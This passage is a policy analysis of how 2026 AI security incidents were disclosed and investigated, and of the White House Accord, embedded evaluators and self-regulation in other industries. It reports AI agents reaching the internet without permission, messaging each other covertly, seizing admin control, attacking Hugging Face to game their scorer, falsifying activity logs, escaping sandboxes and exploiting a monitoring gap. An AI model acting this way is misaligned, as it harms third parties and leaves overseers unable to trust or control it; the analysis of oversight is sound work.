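| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Warning signs from May; its own role on 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face, on 16 July | 8 days from the end of the break-in, 1 day from knowing its role |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July to the organisations, 30 July to the public | Anthropic | At least 3 months from the earliest breach, 6 days from finding all three |
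| Meta's models | Unclear | Unclear | August | Meta | Unclear |
| Google's case | May | Unclear | September | The press | About 4 months |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September, to the government | Unclear | 84 days |
| Anthropic's false submissions to the State Department | May and August | Late September | 8 October to the department, 9 October to the public | Anthropic | Over 4 months from the first, about 2 weeks from discovery |

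In the Hugging Face case and Anthropic's three breaches, the developer went public within a week of working out what had happened. Most of the delay came earlier, when the developer had the evidence in its records but had not read or understood it. The long gaps in the Google and Medicare cases are harder to interpret, because they could reflect slow detection or reluctance to speak. Better monitoring would fix slow detection, but reluctance calls for a duty to report. Google confirmed its case only after a press report, which suggests that it was in no hurry to announce it.

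The table includes only incidents that became public, so it can't show what share of incidents developers disclose. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic began reviewing its past security tests for breaches only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to, and it encouraged other developers to do the same. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that the review covered more than 141,000 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had identified all three breaches by the next day, although Anthropic had held evidence of the earliest one since April.

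Anthropic deserves some credit for telling the victims within four days. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions. If that is right, Anthropic could probably have kept those two breaches quiet. But if victims can miss a break-in, there is also less hope that they will discover careless testing and sue.

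### Three warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that an internal team had noticed around 26 May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to agents in a security test and advised that the test could continue.

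On 5 July, after a shared internal service failed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The staff took the service offline, added protections and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI restarted its security tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day.

OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signs "could have triggered an earlier response". It said that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages to each other. By this account, the people who had seen the behaviour and the people with authority over the response did not have the same information, which is a different failure from the commercial pressure that critics usually allege. The explanation is plausible, but no outside reviewer has published a check of it.

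Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network. The software developer Simon Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

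### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate some of its findings, and asked METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI for six days. They published 91 pages of findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on the same day that OpenAI published its own report.

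OpenAI chose the reviewers but did not pay them. It gave them free use of its models for the analysis, which they valued at about $400,000. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the design of the security test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

The reviewers saw far more than an ordinary outside tester does. They read about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the models' raw reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. It then invited the reviewers back twice, and on the last visit gave them nearly 1,200 records chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. This added access made the final report much better,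 but it depended on OpenAI's willingness to extend the work.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. Their most important disagreement with OpenAI is about why the agents attacked. The creators of the agents' test estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents given these tasks had set out to fool the program that scored them, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's summary presented the break-in as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve their test. OpenAI discussed cheating elsewhere in its report, so it did not hide the problem, but its summary gives a milder impression of what the agents were trying to do. The agents' recorded reasoning also shows that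 they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, unlike Anthropic's models, which had mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

The reviewers found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records in about 7% of the records they examined. All the examples were small, obvious trials, but the reviewers could not rule out that they had missed subtler falsifications. Even an auditor with every file may therefore have an incomplete account of what the agents did.

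Another weakness was that the three investigators could not read all the material in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and poor judgements, and said they could not rule out that it had misled them, but they saw no feasible alternative in the time available. A longer investigation, or one that used another developer's model, would have been more independent.

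The agreed scope left out much of what a regulator would want to know. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all of the evidence came from the last week of that period. The reviewers did not examine the warning signs in May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation, its planned repairs or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI itself reported that it had sometimes rewarded models during training after they used unintended methods, but no outsider has yet confirmed how much this contributed.

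The reviewers also could not question the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to it either. The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems directly, though they could ask for more data. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it did remove some details of how the main model had been trained and used. To limit this power, the reviewers had secured the right to describe the terms of their work, and they stated that the text marked every important deletion.

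Wijk and colleagues could not compel OpenAI to produce documents, answer questions or fix faults. They still considered the exercise an excellent precedent, and for a first attempt it probably was. METR wants later investigations to go further. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposes that outsiders determine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work, which could take weeks or months.

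### The pauses and who ended them

The strongest evidence for self-regulation is what the companies gave up after the incidents. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a new monitoring system that adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. OpenAI expects staff to pause that activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts say the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

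Anthropic suspended its security tests on the day it detected a possible problem, and later halted some training. In September, OpenAI again paused training its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

As far as the public record shows, no law required any of this. These acts count against the claim that companies will always put speed before safety. OpenAI said its August pause "put into action" its commitment to slow down or stop.

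But OpenAI and Anthropic acted after outsiders had already been harmed. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let one test continue after an alert and restarted its tests two days after discovering a serious compromise. It paused training on models intended for release only after Hugging Face had published news of the break-in and OpenAI had admitted its role. Anthropic searched its records only after a rival's failure had made the news. This pattern is to be expected when companies have a financial incentive to release models early.

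The September decisions fit the companies' defence better. OpenAI said it had contained the research model's escape, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra before any public release because of internal test results. It may have learned from July to stop at a smaller warning. But by then OpenAI faced a Senate inquiry and investigations by state attorneys general, so the decisions do not show what it would have done without outside scrutiny. A costly pause by a developer that had no recent scandal and was not under investigation would be more convincing.

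Self-regulation worked in 2026 in that developers corrected themselves at real expense, but they did so mainly after public harm. An outside checker might not have prevented that harm. The staff who judged the alert of 27 June knew more about the test than a visitor would have, and a visitor might have made the same mistake. But an outsider with continuing access would have had two other chances to object, in late May and on 5 July, and could have raised the alarm without first persuading a busy manager.

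OpenAI also decided when it was safe to resume training. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments, and in some cases they succeeded by using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports, but did not announce this until 23 October. The testing seems to have been serious, since it uncovered faults that embarrassed the company, but OpenAI both designed the test and judged the result.

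On 22 October METR and Redwood published the results of a separate pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. As before, outside reviewers had made useful findings, but the public had to rely on the developer's word that it had fixed the problems.

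### Subpoenas, hearings and unanswered questions

Government investigators can demand evidence that invited reviewers have to request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, opened an investigation in the summer. Ruberry (2026) pointed out in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that it became public on 30 September, one day after the White House Accord was signed. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which resemble subpoenas, as a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

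*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that each FTC demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The FTC also plans to send demands to outside AI organisations and compel leading executives to testify.

The FTC is independent of the companies and has much more power than METR and Redwood, but it is asking the narrower question of whether unfair or deceptive practices harmed consumers. The law against such practices applies more clearly to a company that misled customers about its safeguards than to one that told the truth and still lost control of its agents. The main victim in July was also another business rather than a consumer. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), FTC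 chairman Andrew Ferguson wants to enforce existing law and has warned that companies may use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

The Republican senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into OpenAI on 9 September. His letter contained 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) quotes his accusation that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue. Hawley cited the METR and Redwood review, which had not examined what OpenAI knew or when. OpenAI's own report supports his claim better because it records the decision of 27 June, but it also suggests that senior staff did not understand what the agents were doing.

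OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). It had been less forthcoming with the House of Representatives, whose members asked for its internal incident logs by 24 August and received only some of them a week later, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, complained to Sam Altman that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the evidence. The reviewers were critical enough that their independence is not really in doubt, but Casar is right that OpenAI decided who could investigate and for how long.

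Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, before California's and Delaware's did, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents. The Australian government had learned of the Medicare incident 12 weeks late, and a parliamentary hearing there took up the subject.

The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, responded to Anthropic's October disclosure by declaring that AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair the damage, and that this was "not optional". But as Curi and colleagues observed, the statement included no penalty for companies that fail to report incidents, so it is unclear how the requirement differs in practice from a voluntary commitment.

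The inquiries will continue into the next Congress. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both chambers in November, and they and allied groups have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A new cross-party House caucus also plans to assess the causes of incidents as they happen, but it is an informal group and cannot issue subpoenas. Hawley's subcommittee can issue them, but from January it will have a Democratic chair, who may continue or drop Hawley's inquiry.

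## The White House Accord and the offer of outside evaluators

In September 2026, as investigations of the break-ins were beginning, frontier developers twice volunteered to let outsiders check their work. Anthropic, and then OpenAI, promised to give outside assessors much the same access as employees. Seventeen days later, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which each would work with an external auditor or evaluator.

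### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage had they been more capable. He proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian states.

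An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. Amodei wants these evaluators to check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. The rest of his plan depends on them, because outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has slowed down. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

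Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators and called on governments to require them elsewhere. Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic had six METR employees at work by 15 October, but OpenAI had not yet presented a plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR and Redwood had reviewed some of OpenAI's systems earlier that year, but a single review does not give outsiders continuing access.

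CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out METR's terms. The six have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined deletions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the deleted material.

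METR had to negotiate for this freedom. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the talks, according to a person familiar with them. Its public promise in September probably strengthened METR's position, since failed talks would have embarrassed the company.

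Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. The company is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture.

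Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR comes close to this standard because it takes no money from AI companies and relies on donations and public funds. Faculty meets it less clearly because its owner, Accenture, has a large commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reports that the two companies have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together.

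The small number of evaluators is another weakness. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. He still prefers the arrangement to none. METR's experience at OpenAI supports his concern, since three investigators could not read all their material in six days. Anthropic's evaluators have more time, but they can't easily ask for help because even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects may not see their work.

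Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect. A bank supervisor works for an agency that can order changes, but METR can only publish its criticism.

### Four layers of controls

The Accord, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", fits on one page plus signatures. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. The signatories begin from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and agree to four layers of controls:

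1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent it from hacking.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
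4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work, receives reports from the internal and external checkers, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Under the Accord, the auditor does not have to judge whether a developer's controls are adequate or whether a model is safe to release. Suppose a developer designs its monitoring to raise an alert when an agent reaches the internet, and the monitoring always does so. The auditor could truthfully report that the control operates as intended, even if agents were exchanging messages that the monitoring was not designed to detect.

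The signatories also left open who chooses the auditor, what "independent" means and how much the auditor may see. Business Standard notes that they set no common testing method and that the government has appointed no common auditor. The signatories did not promise to publish the auditor's reports. If the auditor finds a fault, the board committee should see that the company fixes it, but the company has no deadline and no duty to stop training or delay a release in the meantime, or to tell anyone outside the company.

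METR's arrangement with Anthropic would probably satisfy the Accord's provision for an outside evaluator, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the Accord as advocating similar steps. But a consultant who visits for a week and reports in confidence might also satisfy the provision, so the Accord doesn't oblige the other signatories to match what Anthropic has given METR.

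### Target dates from the December meeting

Administration officials met representatives of the signatories on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the Accord. CNA (2026) reports the dates that the White House announced:

| Date | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team and hired the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for putting internal controls in place |
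| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to check, because outsiders can ask each company in January to name its auditor. The White House used firmer language for some steps than for others, saying that the companies had "committed" to the minimum standards but only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet.

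The order of the steps is a problem because companies can hire their auditors a month before they adopt the standards that the auditors will presumably apply. The board committee may meet only weeks after the auditor starts work, too soon to have much evidence about whether the controls are effective. No date has been announced for completing an audit. It is also unclear whether "minimum internal standards" means one standard for all six companies or a separate standard that each company writes for itself.

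### Government testing by invitation

President Trump had already created a voluntary role for government testers in an earlier order. That order, issued on 2 June 2026, directed federal agencies to develop a framework that lets developers give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk notes that the order expressly rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the order as a response to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models.

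Government testers can contribute knowledge that private ones lack. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants compulsory reviews, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity or the security clearances to replace the government. His argument is most convincing for weapons and cyberattacks, where the relevant threats may be secret. But a developer with a worrying model can decline to submit it, and 30 days of access before release would not have exposed the failures at OpenAI that summer, because they happened during internal testing.

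### The three questions applied

| Checker | Who appoints and pays it | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord's internal team | The company | Not specified | Repairs, if managers support it |
| The Accord's external auditor | The company hires it | Not specified | Nothing specified |
| The Accord's board committee | The company's board, presumably | Reports from the other checkers | Repairs, through the board's authority |
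| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose it, but donors and public bodies fund it | Nearly everything Anthropic's risk assessors see | Nothing, though it can publish without approval |
| Government testers under the June order | The government | Models that developers volunteer, for up to 30 days | Nothing |

None of the outside evaluators can stop a release. METR has the best combination of funding and access, but Anthropic gave it that access voluntarily and could presumably end the arrangement. METR has some influence because it has the right to publish, and investors, customers and legislators can act on what it reports. An auditor under the Accord might not have that right.

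The board committee is the only checker in either scheme with real authority over managers, so the Accord depends heavily on directors. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's directors said on 17 November 2026 that they did not intend to bring back their chief executive, who had resigned, but they reversed that decision by 23 November after President Trump lobbied them. This reversal suggests that even a board committee independent of managers may give way to political pressure.

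### The 2023 faults, three years later

The 2023 White House commitments assigned nobody to check whether companies kept them. The Accord corrects this by requiring each signatory to give that job to a team, an auditor and a board committee. Its controls are not limited to models more powerful than those on the market, and they also apply during training. The 2026 break-ins showed that models can already do harm at that stage.

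In other respects the Accord is weaker than the 2023 commitments. The 2023 signatories promised to report publicly on what their models could do, which gave Wang and colleagues material to score. The Accord contains no similar promise, so a researcher repeating that study would have little to score beyond the December dates. Wang and colleagues also recommended commitments that fit each company's role, but Nvidia, best known for its chips, signed the same text as OpenAI. Fewer companies have signed the Accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and two Palantir executives came to the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, although all three companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

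The Accord's wording is also loose. Its signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and they used "will" only for their promise to meet regularly about standards. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can show that a company has breached them. The committee reviews foreign investments for threats to national security, and by law its agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

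This criticism is slightly too harsh, because the signatories declared that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A company would clearly break that commitment if it never hired an auditor, but it could hire a weak one and say it had complied, and nobody has the authority to overrule it.

### The case for keeping it voluntary

Supporters of the Accord see it as evidence that the industry can govern itself. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump praised its "tremendous self-policing" and called it "morally binding", and that his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Mark Zuckerberg said every major American lab had committed to several layers of audits and reviews, which he called a significant positive step.

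Speed is their best argument. METR was inside Anthropic less than five weeks after Amodei's essay, and few legislatures could have passed a law in that time, let alone staffed an agency. Amodei adds that good practice spreads through competition, which he calls a "race to the top". He says that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it. Altman's quick promise fits this account, but OpenAI's slower start shows that companies can copy a promise sooner than the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz raises a deeper objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI, and he considers even its best safety practices badly inadequate.

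Companies also understand their systems better than outsiders do, which is a good reason to make them responsible for designing controls, but not to let them check the results alone. Anthropic itself uses this gap in knowledge to justify embedded evaluators. The sensible response to the gap is to give outside evaluators access to the company, and a law could secure that access as well as a promise could.

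Competition with China is a more serious consideration. The administration named its 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), and Amodei also believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a reason to oppose a long mandatory pause, but a much weaker reason to oppose requiring companies to admit an auditor, since the companies themselves present outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing it down.

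Others argue that existing law already gives companies reason to be careful. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, prefers enforcing existing law to writing new rules. Crowell & Moring describe private plaintiffs, state attorneys general and federal regulators as increasingly aggressive in investigating alleged harms from AI. A voluntary promise can add to a company's legal risk, since the FTC might treat a false claim that it has an independent auditor as deceptive. Vague promises reduce that risk because it is hard to prove that a company lied about a standard it never defined, and lawsuits usually come only after the harm has happened.

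Competition law can also hinder voluntary cooperation, because it restricts agreements between rivals and the Accord's signatories plan to agree on standards together. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support.

The remaining argument is that early rules may lock in the wrong methods. Amodei makes a related point about slowing down. He thinks it made little sense in 2023, because models were then so limited that using the extra time to study their risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The Accord's signatories likewise say only that it "may make sense" to turn their steps into law over time. Voluntary trials help here, because legislators learned from the dispute over METR's right to publish which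 terms companies resist and which they can accept.

But a law could give an independent auditor the right to access and publish, and leave the choice of tests to people who can revise them every few months. Postponing any law is also risky if companies can abandon the voluntary arrangements in the meantime. Voluntary governance is open to the same industry capture that some opponents of regulation fear, because under the Accord the companies write the standards themselves.

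Amodei, who signed the Accord, called it only "a start". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that three months earlier he had argued that transparency laws were no longer enough and called for compulsory third-party tests, with a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models. In November he included embedded evaluators among his principles for legislation.

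## Self-regulation and outside audits in other industries

Under the White House Accord, each developer hires its own auditor, as is normal in accounting, food safety and pollution control. Other industries have relied on voluntary codes, inspection by fellow companies, or a public regulator that uses the company's own engineers. Evidence on how these methods work comes from chemicals, nuclear power, factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, and the Boeing 737 MAX.

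### Chemical companies without sanctions

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required members to keep reducing their waste but did not specify by how much. Members set their own targets and graded their own progress each year, much as AI developers do under their safety frameworks. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled anyone by the time two business school researchers examined the results.

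*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, so the researchers could follow about 3,600 facilities belonging to roughly 1,500 firms until 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

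Firms that polluted more than predicted were more likely to join the programme. After joining, members improved more slowly, relative to their sectors, than non-members did. Total emissions showed a similar pattern. Non-members' average annual improvement was about 11 percentage points higher after 1990 than before, compared with less than 2 points higher for members.

The evidence that members did worse than non-members is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, and the study did not measure accidents or emergency planning. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and the programme may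 have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

The researchers blame the lack of sanctions. Outsiders saw the same badge on every company, so a heavy polluter could join to improve its image, and a member could relax after joining. A better reputation for the industry also benefited firms that had done nothing to earn it. Lenox (2004) calls this free riding in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. The association had limited power to stop it because American competition law restricts the penalties that rivals can impose on one another.

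This explanation is plausible, but the study could not test it directly because all the members were under the same lenient rules, with none facing penalties for comparison. The industry later tightened the programme. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it responded to the criticism by saying it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King's later account, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, cites a federal report that credits the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. An industry can therefore correct a weak scheme, but this one had help from outsiders with access to public emissions data.

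### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

The best case for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American reactor operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry-funded body that inspects every plant. Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* credits the institute with transforming how the industry ran its reactors.

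Peer pressure is part of the explanation. The institute gives plants numerical grades, inspects them with teams that include experienced staff on loan from other operators, and brings the chief executives together. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes Jim von Suskil of the power company NRG Energy as saying that the chief executives are "really challenged by their peers" about their decisions and results. Another executive said that when the institute's head calls, "you call him back immediately".

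Operators also have money at stake in each other's plants. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners share part of the cost of a very large accident at any one reactor. Jack Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insured. He is a fierce critic of the government regulator, so he has a reason to praise the alternative. But James Ellis, a former head of the institute, also lists insurance rates among the ways it holds operators to account.

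The institute is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown order. They borrow Rees's image of a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" to describe the NRC, which an operator has to consider even when it does not intervene.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the institute needed the NRC. The plant shut down on 31 March 1987 after control room operators were repeatedly caught asleep. *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reports that in September the NRC's chairman told the owner's executives they could not restart it soon. The following January, the institute's president, Zack Pate, wrote of "serious performance problems" and reviewed its past evaluations of the plant. Austin (1988), who forwarded the letter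 to the NRC on the owner's behalf, thought it raised no new substantive issues. If he was right, the institute's inspections had found the problems, but its private pressure had not been enough to fix them.

It is hard to say how much of the industry's improvement the institute caused. Every American operator belonged to it, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was changing its own rules in the same years. The institute also keeps its assessments confidential, which may make operators more candid but stops outsiders from checking its grades.

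Some critics think the NRC was a fairly weak regulator. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, accuses it of giving in to the industry. The report quotes a commissioner's complaint in 1985 that the agency put the chance of another severe accident within 20 years at about 50-50 and still would not act. No American reactor has had such an accident since. This is only modest evidence in the institute's favour, because at those odds there was about an even chance of 20 years without an accident even if nothing improved.

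After BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, the presidential commission that investigated proposed a safety body for offshore drilling modeled on the nuclear industry's. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*, it would have supplemented government regulation rather than replaced it. The commission's own chapter on the industry, *Safety is not proprietary*, calls for both more effective government oversight and a change in the companies' safety culture.

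### Hired and assigned auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Despite these safeguards, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors had therefore probably not taken all the measurements.

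Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different audit system. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years. Engineering colleges repeated some of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plants. Near the end of the study, the researchers made the same repeat visits to a sample of plants under the existing rules to compare the two systems.

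| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Random assignment |
| Payment | About 24,000 rupees, from the plant | 45,000 rupees on average, from a central pool |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew of | 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year |
| Particle readings that auditors put just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
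| Repeat readings that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit for particles in smoke. Ordinary auditors reported that 93% of plants were within that limit, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% were above it. Across all pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings. The reforms cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

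Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. Since the firms were the same, this is strong evidence that the incentives made the difference. The sample was too small for Duflo and colleagues to test the effects of assignment, central payment, repeat checks and bonuses separately. But reported pollution jumped exactly when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own.

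Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with nearly all of the drop at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The way the regulator punished violations explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of violations below one and a half times the limit. The reforms raised the chance of detection (p in the two-firm example), but this mattered little where the penalty (F) was small.

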